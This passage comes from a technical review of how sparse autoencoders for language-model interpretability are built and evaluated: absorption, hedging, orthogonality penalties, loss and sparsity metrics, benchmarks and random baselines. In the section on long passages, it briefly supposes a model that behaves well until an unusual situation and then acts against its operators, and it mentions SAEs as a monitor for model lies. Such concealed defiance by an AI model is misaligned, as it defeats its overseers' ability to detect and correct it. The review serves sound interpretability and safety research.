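The experiment's author agreed about the ontology but thought this made the result interesting. Even when a model contains concepts that people understand and an SAE finds interpretable latents in it, the latents may not match those concepts. That would matter if the SAE missed a concept people needed to monitor.

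Commenters also criticized the training. The SAE had tied encoder and decoder directions and about 122 latents active at a time, and it was trained on perhaps a tenth or a hundredth of the data it needed. The author's version of OthelloGPT got 5 percent of its moves wrong, compared with 0.01 percent for the original. Untying the directions and moving to an earlier layer raised the number of board-state features found from 9 to 33. A separate team, including Andy Arditi, had already trained SAEs of several widths on layer 6 of the original model and found "extremely similar results". The weaker copy of OthelloGPT is therefore an unlikely explanation for the low count, but better SAE training might still help.

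Later work on chess and Othello models partly supported Bloom's prediction. The researchers looked for latents whose activation reliably indicates a fact about the board, even if they fire on only some of the boards where that fact is true. In one chess SAE, 98 percent of the positions where one latent was active had a white knight on F3. When the latent was above half its maximum strength, 98 percent of positions also had a black bishop on G4. By pooling such latents, the researchers could reconstruct boards much better than with SAEs trained on untrained models, but less well than with linear probes. The SAE's latents therefore contained much of the board state, with single latents covering several squares at once.

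### Absorption and hedging

*A is for Absorption* describes a related failure that, unlike Till's, doesn't require pairs of features that often occur together or a shortage of latents. It occurs when one feature implies another, as being the word "short" implies starting with S. An SAE can add the "starts with S" direction to its latent for "short" and switch off the general "starts with S" latent on that word. One latent then activates instead of two, the reconstruction is still perfect, and the SAE doesn't have to drop any other feature, so even a weak sparsity penalty can cause this.

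A toy experiment in the same paper isolates the cause. Four perpendicular features fired independently, the most common on 25 percent of inputs and the others on 5 percent each, and an SAE with four latents recovered them all. Till's argument also predicts this result, because each feature was more common than any pair. When one of the rarer features was changed to fire only when the most common one did, the SAE absorbed the more common feature into the rarer one.

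The researchers found the same pattern in a Gemma Scope SAE. One of its latents seems to detect words that start with S but doesn't fire on "short", where a latent for that word fires instead. The "short" latent has a cosine of only 0.12 with the probe's "starts with S" direction, about a fifth of the main latent's, but it fires about five times as strongly, so it contributes a similar amount to that direction. When the researchers removed its component along the probe's direction, the latent no longer had a significant effect on the model's spelling of "short". They found absorption in every SAE they tested, and more of it in wider and sparser ones. Their measure probably undercounts absorption, because it only includes cases where a single latent dominates and the general one doesn't fire at all.

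Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, builds on this work and on Till's, and derives both splitting and absorption from the training objective. If "labrador" fires only when "dog" does, no optimal solution has one latent that fires for every dog and another that fires for every labrador. The SAE must either split "dog" into breeds or have the "dog" latent fire only for dogs whose breed has no latent. The proof assumes ideal optimization and an L1 penalty, but a GPT-2 SAE matched the prediction, with no violations among about 14 million pairs of latents. The lack of a hierarchy among latents is therefore no evidence that the model lacks one. Feature splitting is also weak evidence for Bricken and colleagues' reading, since Dorrell shows that the objective favours ever finer splitting as an SAE gets wider.

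Making the SAE narrower creates a different problem. In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) trained an SAE with a single latent on a general feature and a specific feature that implied it. The latent mixed the two, with about a quarter as much of the specific feature as of the general one. This happened because getting both features partly right gives a lower squared error than getting one exactly right. A stronger sparsity penalty didn't help.

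To look for hedging in language models, Chanin and colleagues added 64 latents to trained SAEs and continued training. If an old latent had mixed in part of a feature that now had its own latent, the old latent's direction should shift along the new one's. The shifts were larger than expected by chance at every width they tried, up to 65,536 latents, and largest at 4,096 and below. Widening an SAE reduces hedging but increases absorption, so there may be no width that avoids both.

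### Taking latents apart

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, tested whether latents are atomic. They trained a second SAE, which they called a meta-SAE, on the decoder directions of a 49,152-latent SAE trained on GPT-2 small. The meta-SAE had 2,304 latents and described each original direction with about four of them. The direction for Albert Einstein broke down into parts that included science, famous people, Germany and words starting with a capital E. Given descriptions of the parts, GPT-4o-mini chose the original latent from five candidates correctly 73 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for guessing.

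The parts also resembled the latents of a smaller SAE trained on GPT-2 in the ordinary way. This comparison is much like the arithmetic test Till had proposed, and the result favours his reading. But the meta-SAE explained only 55 percent of the variance in the directions, so the parts it found leave much of a typical latent unexplained. The breakdown also doesn't prove that GPT-2 handles Einstein as several separate variables. A model could have a genuine Einstein feature that points partly towards "scientist" because the two have similar effects on its predictions.

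Besides splitting and recombining features, larger SAEs can capture information that smaller ones miss. Leask and colleagues moved latents one at a time from a larger SAE into a smaller one. Some duplicated what was already there and made the reconstruction worse. Others, including one that fired on the phrase "make sure", improved it, so they carried information the smaller SAE lacked. Since the smaller SAE was incomplete and many of the larger one's latents were combinations, Leask and colleagues recommended choosing the width to suit the task.

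### Training with an orthogonality penalty

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025), in *OrtSAE*, trained SAEs with a penalty much like Till's, though they don't cite him. To keep the computation manageable, they randomly divided the latents into groups of 8,192 at each training step, so the computation grows in proportion to the number of latents. The penalty is the average squared cosine between each latent and its nearest neighbour in the same group. Their main tests used 65,536 latents on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. At an L0 of 70, absorption was 65 percent lower and composition 15 percent lower than in a BatchTopK SAE, a TopK variant that sets the average number of active latents over a batch.

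They repeated the comparison at layer 20 with Matryoshka SAEs. These SAEs are also trained to reconstruct the activation using only the first few latents, so that general concepts get their own latents.

| SAE, at an L0 of 70 | Variance explained | Mean cosine to nearest latent | Composition | Absorption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 0.784 | 0.549 | 0.527 | 0.371 |
| BatchTopK | 0.843 | 0.354 | 0.490 | 0.220 |
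| Matryoshka | 0.811 | 0.148 | 0.349 | 0.015 |
| OrtSAE | 0.836 | 0.112 | 0.340 | 0.095 |

By Till's criterion this is a good result, since reconstruction is barely worse. The drop in absorption is stronger evidence than the drop in composition, because the absorption score compares latents with probes for known concepts. Composition is the share of variance in the decoder directions that a meta-SAE can explain. The penalty would probably lower this score whether or not the directions are atomic, because directions that overlap less are harder to summarize with a few shared parts. Matryoshka SAEs reduce absorption further, but they reconstruct less well and, as Chanin and colleagues found, show more hedging, because their inner levels are in effect very narrow SAEs.

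Till had warned that too strong a penalty would hide true features that happen to overlap. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) gives a reason to expect such features. It proposes that models keep the levels of a hierarchy nearly perpendicular but let features within a level overlap. If so, a uniform penalty would wrongly push related concepts apart. Its own SAE picks latents one at a time and subtracts each one's contribution before choosing the next. *C²R* (2026) argues that a uniform penalty can destroy rare features, which Till wanted to preserve, and scales its penalty by how strongly the latents fire. Combining C²R with OrtSAE worked better than OrtSAE alone.

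All of this assumes that a model has one set of atomic features to find. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) casts doubt on that. Only some latents had a close counterpart in a second SAE, and many of the rest were still interpretable. *A Theory of Atomic Features and Four Testable Predictions* argues that if atomic features exist, wider SAEs should recover a growing set of stable ones, and reports this pattern in SAEs trained on two large embedding models. The findings are compatible if SAEs find some features consistently and others only in some runs.

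The apparent size of that core also depends on what counts as a match. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, proved that two latents can have identical decoder directions but never fire on the same input. Two latents can also have perpendicular directions and always fire together, in exact proportion. Both can happen in SAEs that reconstruct every activation perfectly.

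## Whether to judge by reconstruction, sparsity or interpretability

Researchers have to judge SAEs by indirect scores, and in the 2024 discussions they disagreed about which scores must be good before anyone should trust an SAE's latents.

### Reconstruction

The case for reconstruction is that an explanation of a model should account for what the model does. If patching in an SAE's output ruins the model's predictions, the latents have left out or distorted something the model was using.

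A commenter on *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small* argued that patching in a single SAE could do as much harm as making the model seven times smaller. Bloom's worst SAE raised the model's loss by about 0.3. That is roughly the gap between the Pythia models with 410 million and 2.8 billion parameters on the Pile, a large collection of text. The commenter added that the errors might add up with SAEs at several layers. Another commenter thought the estimate was probably about right, but noted that Bloom had used different text and a different tokenizer, so the losses weren't directly comparable.

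Bloom conceded that his scores were good only compared with earlier results. He also suggested that small errors in an SAE might cause large damage, as they can in DNA sequencing. A sequencer that gets one or two letters of a gene wrong is still very accurate, but bacteria that receive a gene built from its reading may die.

Someone else asked whether the loss mattered for every use, since explaining a narrow task or monitoring a model for lies doesn't require good performance on all text. The critic answered that good loss across all text was a minimum requirement, because almost any method works on a narrow enough range. With a single token, for example, the activation is one fixed vector, which a researcher could call a feature and reconstruct perfectly, but that wouldn't help predict what the model does with other text. The critic also argued that a model of limited size must reuse general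 algorithms across many tasks, so an SAE that captured them should work broadly. The reply was that large models may instead rely on a huge number of simple rules of thumb, and that some narrow explanations generalize fairly well. Researchers had used one such explanation to design inputs that made the model fail. Loss figures alone can't settle this disagreement about how models work.

Loss recovered hides much of this damage because it compares the SAE with zeroing the activation. An SAE that raises the loss from 2 to 3 still scores 91 percent if zeroing raises it to 13. Raw loss can also mislead, because each further reduction takes more compute than the last. A rise from 1.5 to 2 therefore undoes far more training than a rise from 4.5 to 5.

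In a later thread, a critic proposed judging an SAE by how much compute it would take to train a model as weak as the patched one. The critic estimated that GPT-4 patched with OpenAI's 16-million-latent SAE matched a model trained with about a tenth of GPT-4's compute, and that the figure for most SAEs was between 1 and 10 percent. These are rough guesses, because the relationship between compute and loss is hard to work out for most models.

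Gurnee preferred KL divergence because a faithful reconstruction should preserve the probabilities of all tokens, not only the one that came next. A commenter objected that some of these differences may be noise. If patching makes the correct token much less likely, the SAE has probably lost something important, but a shift among the wrong tokens might not need explaining. One reply was that KL divergence gives little weight to tokens the original model considered unlikely. Halving a probability of 0.5 contributes 0.35 to the sum, while halving one of 0.001 contributes only 0.0007. But equal KL divergences can mean different amounts of damage in different models, because a strong model might lose most of its internal structure and still predict the most common tokens correctly.

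### Passages longer than the training data

Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, at first got much worse reconstruction from Bloom's SAEs than Bloom had reported, because he tested them on longer passages. Bloom had trained and tested the SAEs on passages of 128 tokens, and Marks reproduced his results after shortening his own passages to that length. Marks's own SAEs for Pythia-70M did not have this problem, perhaps because Pythia represents a token's position differently from GPT-2.

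Evan Anders and Bloom then tested sparse autoencoders on passages of 1,024 tokens. Reconstruction error, L0 and the rise in loss followed reasonable trends up to about the 128th token and then climbed steeply, especially in the early layers.

Two other tests had known answers. In the Children's Book Test, the model reads 20 sentences and fills in a missing word in the next. GPT-2 small answered 41.9 percent of 1,000 questions correctly. With an SAE patched in at an early layer, it got almost none right, while SAEs at later layers preserved about two thirds of its accuracy. On LAMBADA, which has shorter passages, SAEs at early layers did little harm and those at later layers did more.

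Lawrence Chan was encouraged that the loss stayed low up to about 200 tokens, but inferred that SAEs become unreliable on inputs even slightly unlike their training data. If so, they would be a poor way to catch a model that behaves well until an unusual situation arises and then acts against its operators. He thought they might still be useful for other purposes, such as steering a model. Another commenter replied that unusual behaviour can occur without unusual activations. The Children's Book Test is also weak evidence about unfamiliar subject matter, because its passages were longer than those the SAEs had trained on. Training on longer passages might fix the failure on this test without making SAEs better at handling new kinds of text.

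### Sparsity

Good reconstruction means little without sparsity, because a model's own neurons reproduce its activations perfectly without explaining anything. Superposition also works only if few features are active at once, and a person can examine ten active latents much more easily than a thousand. In *Scaling Laws for Dictionary Learning* (April 2024), Lindsey, Conerly and colleagues judged the SAE's training loss, which combines squared error with the L1 penalty, to be a useful proxy for quality, though they had no gold standard.

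A comment under *Do sparse autoencoders find “true features”?* showed that even reconstruction and sparsity together can fail as a test of an SAE. If an SAE is wide enough to have one latent for every direction an activation could take, each activation needs only one latent, so the reconstruction is perfect and L0 is 1. But such an SAE is only a lookup table, and it doesn't show what different activations have in common.

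Till doubted that an SAE with one hidden layer could do this unless all activations had the same length. Suppose a latent fires when an activation extends at least 0.99 along its direction. An activation of length 1 makes it fire only if the activation is within about 8 degrees of that direction. An activation of length 2 can be 30 degrees away and still extend 1.73 along the direction, so it makes that latent and many others fire.

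This reply works for an ordinary ReLU SAE but not for a TopK SAE with $k = 1$, where only the strongest latent stays on. In this case, that latent points in exactly the same direction as the activation. *SAEBench*, which Till co-authored, restates the infinite-width argument as a reason not to rely on reconstruction and sparsity alone.

Nobody could build such an SAE, because the number of latents would grow exponentially with the number of dimensions. The commenter therefore thought both scores were still useful at practical sizes. The commenter also thought too much feature splitting was better than too little, since researchers can still trace how a model computes something when its features are split. Till mostly agreed, but repeated his warning about missed rare features.

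L0 is also a poor guide to how many latents an explanation needs. A commenter who had been using SAEs to trace how a model performs one task compared an SAE with an L0 of 10 to one with an L0 of 50, keeping only the second SAE's 10 strongest latents on each prompt. The commenter reported that the cut-down SAE did better on the task's metric and seemed easier to interpret. If this one informal result holds more widely, researchers could train for better reconstruction and discard weak latents afterwards.

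Weak latents may still matter for fine distinctions. In another small experiment, the three strongest latents were enough for an attention head to pick out "Mary" instead of "John", but the head needed more latents when "Martha" replaced "John". *SAEBench* likewise found no L0 that was best for everything. Lower values often made latents easier to interpret, while higher ones improved reconstruction and reduced absorption. The paper recommends 50 to 150 as a compromise.

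### Interpretability

People train SAEs to understand models, so latents that nobody can interpret are of little use, however well they reconstruct activations. But an interpretable latent may describe the data rather than the model. For example, if a latent fires whenever an image contains a bush, the activation must contain information about the bush, though the network may not use "bush" as a variable in its computations.

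In March 2024, a commenter asked the makers of Neuronpedia, a website for browsing SAE latents, how they would notice this problem. The reply cited Bricken and colleagues' test on a randomized model, whose latents looked noticeably different from the real model's, but acknowledged that a decisive test is hard to design. A good language model should itself learn the structure of its text, so finding that structure in the latents doesn't show whether the model uses it.

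*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* repeated the randomized test on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The researchers replaced the weights with random numbers of the same mean and variance and trained TopK SAEs on the activations. Llama 3.1 70B described 100 latents from each SAE and used each description to judge whether marked tokens activated the latent. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. As a control, they gave every token a new random vector each time it appeared, and the scores fell almost to chance. In the smallest models, the trained version still scored better than the random ones.

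The scores did not capture one difference between the latents in random and trained models. In random models, the latents tended to fire on one or a few particular tokens at every layer, while in trained models they became less tied to single tokens in later layers. The researchers suggest that text already has a sparse structure, which random weights can preserve or strengthen. They don't claim that SAEs find nothing more in trained models than in random ones.

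A LessWrong reply to *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE = dead salmon news?* accepted the result but attributed it partly to the automated scoring. *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations* (Paulo and Belrose, 2026) raises a related problem. When a language model describes a latent and then makes predictions from the description, a low score may come from a bad description rather than an uninterpretable latent.

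### Training on the model's predictions

If reconstruction error is a poor guide to how much an SAE damages the model's predictions, researchers could train the SAE to preserve those predictions directly. A reader suggested this under Anders and Bloom's post, and one reply warned that a measure may stop being a good measure once it becomes a target. Later in 2024, Braun and colleagues published such SAEs, called end-to-end SAEs. They are trained to minimize the KL divergence between the model's original predictions and its predictions when the SAE's reconstructions replace its activations. A second version also tries to match the activations in later layers, to discourage the model from reaching the same predictions by a different route.

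Daniel Lee and Heimersheim compared both versions with ordinary SAEs on GPT-2 small, at an L0 of about 30. They had expected end-to-end training to find the directions that matter most for predictions. But pushing activations along the purely end-to-end SAE's latent directions changed the output least. Its reconstructions were also far from the original activations, despite their low KL divergence. When they lengthened these errors, the KL divergence stayed low up to a length of about 50 and then rose sharply.

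They suspected that this SAE achieves its low KL divergence by using parts of the space where real activations seldom lie, so it could preserve the model's predictions without describing the model's normal representations. They were unsure how far this applied to the version that also matches later layers. The comparison may also be unfair, because end-to-end SAEs preserve more of a model's performance at the same L0.

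Chen, Engels and Tegmark (2025), in *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders*, object that training SAEs through the language model takes a lot of compute and still leaves a significant rise in loss. They keep the SAE fixed and adjust the language model to fit it by adding a small number of weights. This can improve the patching score, but the SAE then describes a slightly different model from the one researchers set out to explain.

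### Benchmarks and practical tasks

Given the disagreement over standards, *SAEBench* applies eight measures to more than 200 SAEs of seven designs. It advises against combining the results into one score because people need SAEs for different things. Better reconstruction at a given L0 did not reliably predict better results on the other measures. Matryoshka SAEs reconstructed slightly worse than the leading designs but did best on five of the eight measures, including absorption and several tests of whether different concepts have separate latents.

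Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, found serious faults in two of those five. One of them, spurious correlation removal, starts with a biased classifier, for example one trained on data where all the doctors are men. It measures how much of the bias disappears when researchers remove the latents linked to gender. Chanin tested it on artificial data with known features, and a perfect SAE containing the correct directions and strengths scored below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs.

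The other faulty measure, targeted probe perturbation, checks whether removing the latents for one profession harms only the classifier for that profession. When Chanin removed 50 or more latents, the score fell as training went on, which would mean that training made SAEs worse. Part of the evidence for Matryoshka SAEs therefore comes from unreliable measures.

Chanin also trained four similar Matryoshka SAEs, each from three random starting points. Only 7 of 34 measures reliably distinguished the four, and 4 of those 7 measured reconstruction. Reconstruction scores are therefore unusually consistent, which helps explain their popularity, though they may still measure the wrong thing.

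A practical task avoids some of these problems, because researchers can compare an SAE with other ways of doing the same job. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues did this in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), using 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as predicting whether a headline ran on a newspaper's front page. They trained classifiers on SAE latents from Gemma 2 9B and compared them with five standard methods applied to the original activations. For each task, they chose the method that did best on validation data and measured its performance on separate test data. They then checked whether adding SAE classifiers to the options improved the test results.

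With plenty of balanced data, this procedure chose an SAE classifier for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly. Kantamneni and colleagues expected SAEs to help more in harder conditions, where a few meaningful latents might make the right pattern easier to find. But SAEs did not improve average performance when there were few examples or one class was much rarer than the other. With mislabelled training data, or test data that differed from it, logistic regression on the original activations did better than an SAE classifier.

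These results are compatible with *SAEBench*'s finding that a classifier does better with a few SAE latents than with equally few coordinates of the residual stream. Latents can be more informative than single coordinates even if a classifier that uses them does worse than one that uses the whole activation. Kantamneni and colleagues also left open whether SAEs help with tasks other than classification.

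### Random baselines

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested whether an SAE could score well without learning the right directions. They made artificial activations from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. Each SAE had 3,200 latents and an L0 of 20, matching the data. When some features were much more common than others, all four SAE designs explained about 71 percent of the variance, but BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the features, almost all of them common ones. TopK SAEs recovered 43 percent. When every feature was equally common, TopK SAEs recovered nearly all of them.

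Chanin's results on artificial data were less bleak. When he paired each latent with a known feature, the average cosine similarity was between 0.56 and 0.79 for nearly all the trained SAEs. But his SAEs had only a quarter as many latents as features, and an average over pairs is a more lenient measure than the share of all features recovered.

Korznikov and colleagues then trained SAEs on real activations, with one part of each SAE held at or near its random starting values. The frozen decoder keeps every latent's decoder direction fixed. The soft-frozen decoder lets each direction move, but keeps its cosine similarity to the starting direction at 0.8 or more. The frozen encoder keeps the detection directions fixed and trains only the thresholds and the decoder. The table gives average results for BatchTopK SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B at an L0 of 160. For each baseline, it shows the better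 of two kinds of random start. Causal editing tests whether changing latents can, for example, make the model place Paris in Japan without changing its answer about which language Parisians speak.

| SAE | Variance explained | Probing, 1 latent | Probing, 5 latents | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
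| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

The baselines came surprisingly close to fully trained SAEs, but the paper's summary puts it too strongly in saying that they match. It gives the baselines 0.87 against the SAEs' 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for probing and 0.73 against 0.72 for causal editing. No single baseline got all of these scores, since the frozen decoder was the best baseline at probing and the soft-frozen decoder at causal editing. Across two language models, the fully trained SAE was significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing and 20 of 30 on causal editing.

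The soft-frozen decoder can also learn more than its name suggests, because a direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a cosine of 0.6 with a feature perpendicular to that point. That is about 30 times the typical value for random directions in Gemma 2 2B's 2,304 dimensions. But a stricter limit of 0.95, which allows a cosine of about 0.3 with such a feature, lowered the causal editing score only from 0.73 to 0.68 and the probing score from 0.66 to 0.64, so most of each score didn't depend on the extra movement allowed by the 0.8 limit.

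Korznikov and colleagues present their result as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not as a rejection of SAEs. They suggest new designs should have to beat these baselines by a clear margin.

Longer training might widen the gap. In *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Liu (2026) measured how similar the directions are in SAEs trained from different random starts. On a small transformer that does arithmetic, reconstruction stopped improving by the 20th pass through the data, but the similarity between SAEs kept rising for more than 1,000 passes. On Pythia-410M, it eventually reached 4.3 to 4.7 times the level expected of random directions. Korznikov and colleagues had seen the early part of this pattern in one of their SAEs. After 5 percent of its training, most of its decoder directions had hardly moved, but it already explained 80 percent of the variance, compared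 with 86 percent at the end.
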